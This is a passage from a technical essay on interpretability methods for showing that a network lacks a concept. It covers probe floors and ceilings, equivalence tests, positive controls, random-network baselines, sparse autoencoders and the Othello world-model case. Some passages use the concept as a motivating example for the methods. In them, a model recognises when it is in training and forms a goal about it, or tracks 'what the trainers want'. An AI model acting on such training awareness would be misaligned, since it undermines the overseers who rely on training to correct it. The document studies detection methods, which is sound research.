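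The case of New York City is less extreme. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama-2. For places around the world, their R² was 0.88 with the smallest version of the model and 0.91 with the largest. Garg's floor, computed from short sequences of letters in each name, was 0.61, so the probes had clearly found something beyond spelling. For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The published score was 0.22 for the smallest model, which is below that interval, and 0.36 for the largest, which is within it. Neither score shows that Llama-2 has a map of the city, because clues in the names, such as a borough or a street number, explain scores of this size.

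The 0.22 does not show that the smaller model lacks a map. The model may have discarded some of the clues in the spelling while adding knowledge of its own. Subtracting the floor from the probe's score would then understate that added knowledge, because the floor still includes the discarded clues.

### Giving the probe the simple features too

Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing to avoid this problem. They imagine activations that encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open, as "leave" does (it can be a noun or a verb). Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on these activations would do worse than one that simply looked at the word, although the activations contain exactly the information that the word lacks. Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline features and another on the baseline features and activations together:

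conditional gain = score(baseline and activations) − score(baseline)

Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline along with the activations, so the activations need to supply only what the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues tried this on ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. Subtracting the word vectors' result from each layer's result gave 0.20 bits of additional usable information about part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline between layers came from the second layer retaining less information about the word itself.

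Hewitt and colleagues used the network's own word vectors as the baseline. Garg instead derives the baseline from the question under study and adds a ceiling, which conditional probing lacks. In the meta-analysis experiment, with linear probes throughout, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the noisier data. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the conditional gain as a share of the headroom stayed at 0.95. The fall in conditional gain on its own would again suggest a damaged representation.

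This conditional share is the better figure to report for a claim of absence. Garg shows that, with ideal probes and unlimited data, the share computed from the activations alone can understate what the activations add to the simple features but never overstate it. Using that share is therefore conservative when claiming that a concept is present, but it can make a concept seem absent when it is not.

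The same reversal affects other choices. Garg could not estimate a ceiling for the language models and set it to 1, which can only lower a positive share. A researcher defending a claim of presence should also use the strongest floor available. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about detecting whether a model has trained on a benchmark, therefore requires the best classifier that can be built from surface differences. But as *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* points out, a higher floor makes it easier to claim that a probe falls below it. Someone who wants to find nothing could keep enriching O until nothing remained above it. Garg recommends stating O, I and T before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines where no single one is the natural choice.

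### Why "not significant" does not mean "absent"

Even with good labels and plenty of headroom, a small test proves little. Suppose a probe gets 54 out of 100 balanced cases right. Guessing would do at least this well about a quarter of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. But a probe with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would get 54 or fewer right about one time in eight, so the test hasn't ruled out that accuracy either.

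To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers first have to say how large an effect would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises them to choose and justify this smallest effect size of interest before seeing the data. They can then run an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the effect is at least that large, rather than that there is no effect. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. It rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between the limits set by the smallest effect of interest in each direction. For a probe's gain over chance, usually only the upper limit matters.

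The number of test cases this takes is easy to work out. Suppose half the cases have the concept, so that guessing scores 50 per cent, and call the smallest gain of interest δ. For a one-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of success when the true gain is zero, the number is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / δ²

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent error rate, the 0.842 comes from the 80 per cent power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

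| Gain over chance to rule out | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 155 |
| 5 points | about 620 |
| 2 points | about 3,900 |
| 1 point | about 15,500 |

With 620 cases, the standard error is 2 points, so the researcher can exclude a true accuracy of 55 per cent only if the probe scores below about 51.7 per cent. If the activations carry a faint trace of the concept that raises the true accuracy to 52 per cent, excluding 55 per cent with the same power requires about 1,700 cases, because the gap is only 3 points.

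These numbers assume that the cases are independent. Ten sentences built from one template may provide little more evidence than one. The numbers also apply to a single probe at a single place in the network. Showing that the gain is below 5 points everywhere in a 32-layer network reading ten tokens requires all 320 tests to succeed, one for each layer and token. An 80 per cent chance of that requires about 2,400 cases, although the same cases can be used in every test.

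### How small an effect still matters

An average gain of 1 point sounds negligible, but it can hide a concept that the network represents perfectly in a few situations. If the activations settle the answer in 2 per cent of cases and leave the probe guessing in the rest, its accuracy is

0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 50% = 51%

Those few cases could be the ones that matter for an argument like Byrnes's. A model that recognises it is in training only when a prompt mentions training could still acquire a goal about training on those occasions. Ruling out such rare recognition by accuracy alone takes the 15,500 cases in the table.

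Log loss can be a more sensitive measure than accuracy here. A probe that gives the right answer with certainty in 2 per cent of cases, and even odds in the rest, reduces the loss by one bit in each of the certain cases, or 0.02 bits on average. A probe that always assigns 51 per cent probability to its chosen answer, and is right 51 per cent of the time, reduces it by only about 0.0003 bits. Both have the same accuracy, but the first extracts about seventy times as much information. Researchers who suspect that a concept is rare but clear can also test for it separately in the situations where they expect it to appear.

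The limit also has to be set relative to the headroom, which is the gap between the floor and the ceiling. If the floor is 50 per cent and the ceiling is 100, a gain of 5 points is a tenth of the headroom. If simple features already score 90 per cent, the same gain is half the headroom, and the test must be able to rule out a gain of 1 point to rule out a tenth.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) set these limits at 0.4 standard deviations in either direction before the run. An estimate whose 95 per cent interval falls inside the limits counts as a "bounded absence", valid for that instrument and sample size. If the interval is too wide to fit, the study leaves the question open.

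*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what models can report about their own computation, has the opposite problem: it has so much data, more than 11,000 paired trials, that even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance. It therefore reports the smallest upper limit on the effect that the data support. For an AUROC in a 5 per cent test, this limit is the estimate minus 0.5, plus 1.645 standard errors. Readers can compare it with their own limit, but a limit calculated from the data cannot by itself show that an effect is negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits exclusion bounds, and treats a result as inconclusive when its bound is larger than any effect size one could justify ignoring.

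*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) shows how much test size matters, using a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. In one format, with 196 items, the data placed a suspected effect of position on Qwen3-4B within 4.5 percentage points of zero, the limit set in advance, and the study counts this as a confirmed null. In a multiple-choice format with fewer items, the bound for the same model was 15.2 points, and the question remained unresolved. An audit plan in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calls a claim of "no difference" "underpowered for its own assertion" if it rests on fewer cases than its own limits require.

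### Giving the probe enough to learn from

Test cases measure how well a particular probe does. They cannot reveal whether a probe with more training would have done better.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to calculate how much training data is enough. They used a standard bound on how far a fitted classifier can fall short of the best one in its class:

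shortfall ≤ √(2 ln(2|F|/ε) / *n*)

Here |F| is the number of classifiers in the class, *n* the number of training examples, and ε the probability that the bound fails. For a linear probe on 4,096 activations, they calculated that about 40,000 examples keep the shortfall within 5 points. That is far too few to guarantee it, because they counted 2³² × 4,097 possible probes. The probe has 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each, which makes 2^(32 × 4,097) possible probes. With that number, the formula gives about 73 million examples.

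Bounds like this describe the worst case, and probes usually learn from far fewer examples. Zhu and colleagues also found in experiments that their suggested sizes always gave more than 80 per cent power to tell two probing set-ups apart. But their method starts from the difference seen in a pilot study, and they say it gives no meaningful recommendation when there is no difference. A researcher who expects to find nothing would have to use the smallest effect of interest instead.

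The practical alternative is to train the probe on, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples and plot the held-out score as a learning curve. If the score is still rising at the end, the probe has not yet shown what the activations contain. A flat curve is more reassuring, but the score can level off far below what the activations would support.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) gives an example with about the simplest property one could probe for, a digit that appears in an arithmetic question. The aim was to read the digit from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In an early check, a probe scored 40.8 per cent, exactly the accuracy of always guessing the most common digit. Researchers would usually conclude from this that the activations did not represent the digit.

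Merin then made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit. Any difference between their activations must come from the digit, and subtracting the average of the ten removes everything they share. On questions not used in training, a probe trained on these differences identified the digit 79 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model, where random guessing scores 10 per cent. Ordinary probes, which take one prompt at a time, scored between 19 and 43 per cent after training on 5,249 questions. With 45,249 questions, the best score in either of the two larger models was 52 per cent. The last doubling of the training data added less than one point on the original kind of question, so scores had nearly levelled off while the probes still missed much of the available information. The digit did affect the activations, but its effect was small compared with that of everything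 else that varied between questions.

Merin advises researchers to try such minimal pairs before they treat a failed probe as a sign that a concept is absent. Because the method needs all ten versions of a question, it shows that the digit left a trace but not that anyone could read the digit from a single prompt. Every token that Merin varied also left a trace, including an irrelevant number and the name of a colour, so a minimal pair that adds or removes "not" will almost certainly reveal a difference. A researcher interested in denial therefore needs pairs that vary denial independently of the word "not".

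### Planting a signal and testing a known case

Even with a good learning curve and a large test set, the procedure as a whole may be unable to detect the concept. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) notes that in physiological measurements, a failed measurement and a missing effect "produce the same number". A positive control distinguishes the two by applying the same procedure to something known to be present.

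A researcher can measure how weak a signal a probing procedure can detect by planting signals of known strength. The researcher chooses a direction in the activations, adds a small amount along it whenever a sentence has the concept, and runs the whole procedure again, including the fitting of the probe. Repeating this at different strengths gives the weakest signal that the procedure reliably finds. If the activations are normally distributed along that direction, and the other activations do not help to cancel the noise, a shift of *d* standard deviations lets the best linear probe reach an accuracy of Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 55 per cent corresponds to a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and 51 per cent to about a twentieth. A researcher who wants to rule out a 5-point gain over chance should therefore check that the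 procedure finds a planted shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, used a planted signal to interpret a negative result about checkpoints. Truong tested whether fifteen measurements of a small transformer's internals could be used to match checkpoints from separate training runs that would respond alike to a brief change in training. The measurements seemed to improve the matching by 16.1 per cent. But when Truong shuffled the part of them that simpler quantities could not explain, 30 per cent of the shuffled versions did at least as well.

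Truong then injected signals of known strength and found that the procedure detected them only when they were substantially stronger than the level measured in the real data. Truong concludes that insensitivity is an unlikely explanation for the negative result. But the control supports only the conclusion that the procedure would have detected these stronger signals. It could have missed one as weak as the measured level. The injected signals were also linear, so the control doesn't show whether the procedure would find a concept stored nonlinearly, like the exclusive-or of two features.

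The other kind of positive control is a network that has the concept. For a claim about an early checkpoint, the obvious choice is a later checkpoint of the same network that other evidence has shown to have the concept. If the procedure doesn't find the concept there either, its failure on the early checkpoint is not evidence that the concept is absent. The control should also have the same scope as the conclusion. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* reports positive controls for each individual as well as for the group, because its conclusion concerned individuals. Similarly, a claim about layer 3 needs a control in which the procedure finds the concept at layer 3.

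Such controls catch bad tests. To find out whether a model had added two numbers or only stored a mixture of them, Merin compared how well probes could read the sum and the difference in addition and subtraction problems. The test failed on a control, a value that the model was about to write down. Probes at that point could read almost any function of the two numbers with 99 to 100 per cent accuracy, so the right answer could not score noticeably higher than the others. Merin replaced accuracy with the share of variation in the activations that each candidate explained, and the new test passed on two new controls. Without the first control, Merin could have mistaken a negative result from the faulty test for evidence that a model had not added the numbers.

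A finished network may represent the concept far more strongly than the early checkpoint would, which makes it an easy control to pass. Merin recommends a control with the same signal strength as the case being tested. One way to get closer to that strength is to run the procedure on successively earlier checkpoints, starting from the finished network, and to plant weaker signals where a natural one is no longer available.

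## Comparing with untrained networks and arbitrary labels

Suppose that a probe for negation scores 75 per cent on held-out sentences at an early checkpoint. If the probe scores just as well on an untrained network, meaning one with the same architecture and random weights, the result is only weak evidence against the claim that the trained network lacks the concept at that stage. The untrained network has not learned about negation, so a probe can reach that score without the network having learned the concept.

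### What random layers pass along

Random weights scramble the input but rarely lose any information, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved. Random layers can even make information easier to read. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that in a small classifier of handwritten digits, random layers alone cut the error of linear probes from 8 to 2 per cent.

The exclusive-or of two negations shows how this can happen. Many networks contain units that compute a weighted sum and output its positive part, which is the sum itself if it is above zero and 0 otherwise. In "It is (not) true that she did (not) leave", let *x*₁ and *x*₂ again mark the two places where "not" can appear, and take a unit *u* that outputs the positive part of *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1:

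| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *u* | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*u* | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe that reads *x*₁ and *x*₂ gets nowhere, but one that also reads *u* gets every case right.

A random unit will hardly ever have exactly these weights, and it doesn't need them. Write *u*₁₀ for a unit's output when only the first "not" is present, and so on. In all four cases

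*u* = *u*₀₀ + (*u*₁₀ − *u*₀₀)*x*₁ + (*u*₀₁ − *u*₀₀)*x*₂ + D*x*₁*x*₂, where D = *u*₀₀ + *u*₁₁ − *u*₁₀ − *u*₀₁

If D is not zero, a linear probe can solve this for the product *x*₁*x*₂, which is enough to compute the exclusive-or. With random weights, D is practically never zero for a unit that is on in some of the four cases and off in others. A layer with hundreds of random units is likely to contain many such units.

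In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use an older theorem to argue more generally that, with enough random nonlinear features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, an untrained network received a complicated transformation of two hidden numbers. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. Recovering information from an untrained network is harder with real inputs. When they probed DINOv3, an image model, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, the average R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy.

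### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways of labelling a set of points that a linear rule can reproduce. For N points in *d* dimensions, with two possible labels and no special alignment among the points, the number is

2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose *d*)]

With the four negation sentences on two axes, a linear rule can reproduce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are the exclusive-or and its opposite. Adding the unit *u* moves the points into three dimensions and raises the count to 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, so a linear rule can then reproduce any labelling.

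A probe that reads 1,000 activations can reproduce every labelling of 1,001 examples and half the labellings of 2,002, but only about one in 80,000 of the labellings of 2,200. So when a probe has about as many activations to read as examples to learn from, only its held-out score counts.

Testing a probe on held-out examples doesn't remove the need to compare it with one trained on an untrained network. A random unit that makes the exclusive-or readable does so for new sentences too. And because words recur, a probe that has memorised "leave" as a verb will usually be right about it in sentences it has never seen.

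### Untrained language encoders

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) fitted nonlinear probes to LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. The probes predicted each word's part of speech and its supertag, a much more detailed label for its role in the sentence. Zhang and Bowman fitted the probes once with all the labelled sentences and again with 1 per cent of them.

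| Accuracy (%) | Untrained LSTM layers | Best trained network | Commonest tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all labels | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech, 1% of labels | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertag, all labels | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Supertag, 1% of labels | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe given enough labels can identify the neighbouring words from the activations and memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. They tested this by training probes to identify nearby words, and the probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. Training had made nearby words harder to identify from the activations, even though it made grammar easier to identify.

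Changing the amount of labelled data can even reverse the result. One of their networks had learned only to reproduce its input sentence. Part-of-speech probes on its first layer scored 2 points below those on the untrained network when trained with all the labels, but 6 points above them when trained with 1 per cent of the labels. Someone who had used only the full set of labels would have concluded that training the network had added nothing about parts of speech.

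John Wieting and Douwe Kiela reported in 2019 that random encoders also do well on whole sentences. On standard classification tasks, trained sentence encoders did surprisingly little better than random encoders that used the same kind of pre-trained word vectors.

### Arbitrary labels

An untrained network shows what the architecture and the input provide. It doesn't show how much of a score comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured that by giving the probe something meaningless to learn. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. "Leave" might always count as an adjective. There is no grammar in these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the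 two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

On the first layer of ELMo, three probes that did equally well on real parts of speech turned out to differ widely in selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Arbitrary labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

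The control also prevented a false finding of absence. The larger nonlinear probe predicted part of speech with 97.0 per cent accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 97.1 per cent from an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors. Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy alone could suggest that the second layer encodes nothing about part of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 8.8 on the second layer and 1.6 on the untrained network, and with linear probes selectivity was 31.4 and 20.6. Probes on the untrained network could rely on word identity. Word identity was harder to read from the second layer, so its probes must have relied on something else to reach about the same accuracy.

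For negation, a researcher could give each verb a random yes-or-no label. The arbitrary labels should follow whichever shortcut the probe seems most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One set of control labels therefore assigns a single random label to each position. A second set shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which tests whether the probe can tell successes from failures there. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

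### What a control score measures

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but object to this one. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas a control task gives it the same tag every time. The best possible model for such a task is a lookup table that guesses the commonest tag for unfamiliar words. Success at this says little about how well a probe could work out real grammar for itself. They propose control functions, which keep the real labels and simplify the activations instead, for example by keeping only the identity of the word. If *c* is the control function, the quantity of interest is

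gain = *I*(C; A) − *I*(C; *c*(A))

The fastText vectors that they compared with BERT served this purpose.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number reflects both the probe's errors and the effort of finding a good probe. Memorising thousands of words therefore takes many bits even when it produces the same accuracy, and researchers no longer have to tune the probe against a control task.

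A further objection is that a control score partly measures how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations. Hewitt and Liang attribute the score to the probe alone because they assume that activations can't contain arbitrary labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its own method scored 74.5 per cent on arbitrary part-of-speech labels, which by this standard would make it the least selective of the probes compared in the paper, although another experiment there suggested the opposite. If the score did come from the probe alone, the probe should learn the labels equally well from any activations. But in Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same kind of linear probe scored 75.7 per cent on arbitrary labels with the untrained network, 71.2 with ELMo's first layer and 65.2 with its second.

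Selectivity is a poor guide for showing that a concept is absent. It favours weak probes, which are the most likely to miss a concept, and it can fall below zero even when the information is clearly present. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. Nonlinear probes scored 92.5 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 86.5 per cent on the untrained network, yet their selectivity on ELMo was −1.0. Barez and colleagues still recommend selectivity as a baseline in their survey, but they take a low value to mean only that we cannot tell what the probe has used.

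The control task is more useful here as a check that the probe can learn something from the layer. Suppose a probe learns arbitrary labels for verbs from a checkpoint's activations but fails to learn negation from the same activations with the same number of examples. Then it didn't fail because the probe was too weak, or the dataset too small, to learn anything from that layer. It might still be the wrong kind of probe for the way the network encodes negation.

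### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders let researchers look for concepts without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a model that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then examine what text makes each feature active. If a feature responds to legal language, for example, they infer that the network represents legal language.

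In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to randomised versions of them. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature from text that activated it, and a model then used the explanation to judge where else the feature was active. In the largest Pythia model, these explanations worked about as well for the randomised versions as for the trained one. They were close to useless only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

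A toy calculation suggests why. Suppose language data is already a sparse mixture, *x* = D*z*, where only a few entries of *z* are active at once and the columns of D are the features' directions. A random layer W turns this into W*x* = (WD)*z*. This changes the directions but not *z*, so a sparse autoencoder can still find the active entries. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make activations sparser than their input, but they did not settle which effect matters more.

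Features from random networks, however, tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to more words in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of each feature's activity across words, which distinguished trained from random networks where the explanation scores did not. A feature that is easy to describe is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a concept, particularly if the feature depends on one word.

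In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models and randomized the autoencoder's dictionary instead, restricting what the autoencoder could learn. In the mildest restriction, each dictionary direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. These dictionaries scored close to unrestricted ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts such as the country a city is in.

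This restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a large component in a space with more than two thousand dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Completely frozen directions did worse, accounting for 58 per cent of the variation in activations in one comparison, against 85 per cent for the unrestricted dictionary, and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts.

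In some settings, however, even a completely frozen dictionary detected concepts from single features as well as an unrestricted one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since some of its tens of thousands of random features will line up with a given concept by chance. A dictionary can also leave out concepts that the network represents, so neither finding a feature nor failing to find one settles whether the network represents the concept.

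### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, a standard analysis found some whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has this problem and others, since probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Correcting for the number of tests removes some spurious findings. Others remain because the effect is large compared with guessing, and disappear only when compared with results from a random network.

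Its remedy is a hypothesis test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B networks with random weights, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The work applies this to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than chance, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The random networks for this task kept the trained word vectors, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead.

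The first task does not establish that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The test used 1,000 sentences, and BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, though it never became significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding from the second task that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

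### What a tie means, and what a win means

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that linear probes could read properties such as drug-likeness from a network that designs molecules. But on 32,054 molecules, probes on an untrained version of the network scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained version for every property. For drug-likeness, the two scores were 0.581 and 0.586. The paper concludes that these high probe scores are not evidence that the network acquired chemical knowledge.

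A tie like this, if the estimates are precise enough, shows that training added nothing that this kind of probe can detect at this point in the network. The information may still be there, and the network may use it. For example, training could leave unchanged the random unit that makes the exclusive-or of two negations readable, and change only a later layer so that it starts to use that unit's output. A probe on the unit's own layer would score the same before and after training, even though only the trained network uses the exclusive-or. This matters for Byrnes's argument about goals, because the network may need very little training to act on a distinction that random weights already make readable.

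The untrained score shares a weakness with other floors, because a trained network may discard word identities while adding grammar, and the two changes can cancel out. Conditional probing avoids this problem here too, with the untrained network's activations as the baseline.

If a probe does better on the trained network than on the untrained one, that supports the claim that training made the concept easier to decode, provided that the labels isolate the concept. It doesn't show that later parts of the network use the concept.

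Kutluozen and colleagues suggest a supplementary measure that reverses the probe, estimating how much of the variation in the activations the probed properties account for. The positions in drawn scenes accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in trained DINOv3 and 2 per cent in the untrained copy, a far wider gap than with forward probes. But on two other image collections, the trained network did better with forward probes and worse on the reverse measure. A network could also use a concept that accounts for a tiny share of its activity, so a low figure is not evidence that the concept is absent.

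### Choosing the random network and the number of seeds

The right comparison depends on the claim.

| Comparison network | What a trained network has gained if it beats it |
|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | Something from training, perhaps only in its word vectors |
| Trained word vectors, random weights elsewhere | Something in its layers beyond the word vectors |
| Random weights in one block of layers | Something from that block |
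| An earlier checkpoint of the same network | Something learned since then |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists randomly rotating the activations as a control. This is useless for a linear probe, which can learn weights rotated to match, but it does test claims about individual units.

The size of the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues compared Pythia's actual weights from before training with random weights drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix. On several measures, the network with matched weights behaved more like the trained network than the one with the actual starting weights did. A researcher who wants to know what training did should include the actual starting weights, and can use the matched weights to check whether a difference comes merely from the scale of the weights.

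The probe's settings have to suit both the trained and the untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues first used one fixed penalty on large probe weights, which put the untrained DINOv3 at a disadvantage because its activations varied less. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained network's R² doubled from 0.33 to 0.66. Someone arguing that a network represents a concept could make the concept look learned by keeping the settings that suited the trained network.

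The formula for *p* sets the minimum number of random networks. With 19 of them, the smallest possible value is 1/20, or 0.05, and with 100 it is just under 0.01. Testing each of 32 layers separately, with a standard correction for 32 tests, would require 639. Comparing only the best layer's score from each network, trained or random, brings the minimum back to 19. The random networks need no training, so each takes only the time to process the inputs and fit the probes.

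To claim that a concept is absent, a researcher needs an upper limit on the trained network's advantage over the average random network, and that limit must be below the smallest effect of interest. If scores vary between random networks with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 5 networks has a standard error of 0.9 points, and the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.45. A test set of 620 cases adds an error of about 2 points to the trained network's own score, so after the first 20 random networks, adding test cases usually helps more than adding random networks.

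## Searching for concepts stored in unexpected forms

A probe designed to detect a concept in one form can miss it if the network stores it in another, even with a large test set and many untrained networks for comparison. The best-documented example comes from the board game Othello.

### The Othello board

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network was given only the list of squares played in each game, not the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an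 untrained copy. When they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on ordinary games rose only to 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised its training games.

They then fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
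|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 25.4% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 53 per cent of the time. One that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong half as often, about 26.5 per cent of the time. The linear probe did about this well on the untrained network and only 6 percentage points better on the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". The nonlinear probe found the representation in the trained network but not in the untrained one, so they did not conclude that it was missing.

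Someone with only linear probes might well have reported that the network does not track the board, and a floor and a ceiling would have strengthened the case. Garg computed a floor by predicting each square's state from a record of who placed each disc and when, ignoring flips. These predictions were 80 per cent accurate. The ceiling is 100 per cent, because the moves determine the board, so a probe had plenty of room to beat the floor. Garg's linear probe for colours scored only 74 per cent. Conditional probing supported the same conclusion, since adding the activations to the record of placements lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.1 points.

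Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes reached 75 per cent accuracy for colours at the best layer and 99.6 per cent for the new labels. In Garg's reanalysis, a linear probe for the new labels scored 99 per cent against a floor of 81 per cent, recovering 92 per cent of the headroom.

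The two sets of labels describe the same board, but each is the exclusive-or of the other with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A disc that stays black is therefore "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. Any weight that a linear probe for black puts on the "mine" direction helps on half of the moves and does equal harm on the other half. A nonlinear probe can avoid this problem by combining the direction with whose turn it is.

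The network probably uses the relative labels because a single rule about "my" discs and "yours" covers legal moves for both players, whereas a rule about colours would need two versions. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attended only to every other move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. They also flipped a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, down from 2.72 without the change. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, that short rules about "mine", "yours" and "empty" squares and the latest move could fairly accurately predict the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

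The linear probe did fail, but its failure applied only to colours. A null result always depends on how the concept was described as well as on the network. The same could happen with negation. Suppose a network that reads conversations stores whether each reply disagrees with the remark before it, and whether that remark was a denial. The exclusive-or of these two features determines whether the reply is itself a denial, so a linear probe for denial could fail even though one for disagreement would succeed. A network might also have no linear direction for "what the trainers want", the concept in Wheaton's argument, but have one for "what the author of these instructions wants".

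Nobody can list every possible redescription, so some doubt always remains. One warning sign, from the Othello work, is a nonlinear probe that does far better than a linear one on the trained network but not on untrained ones. In that case, the network may hold the concept under different labels.

### Several values along the same direction

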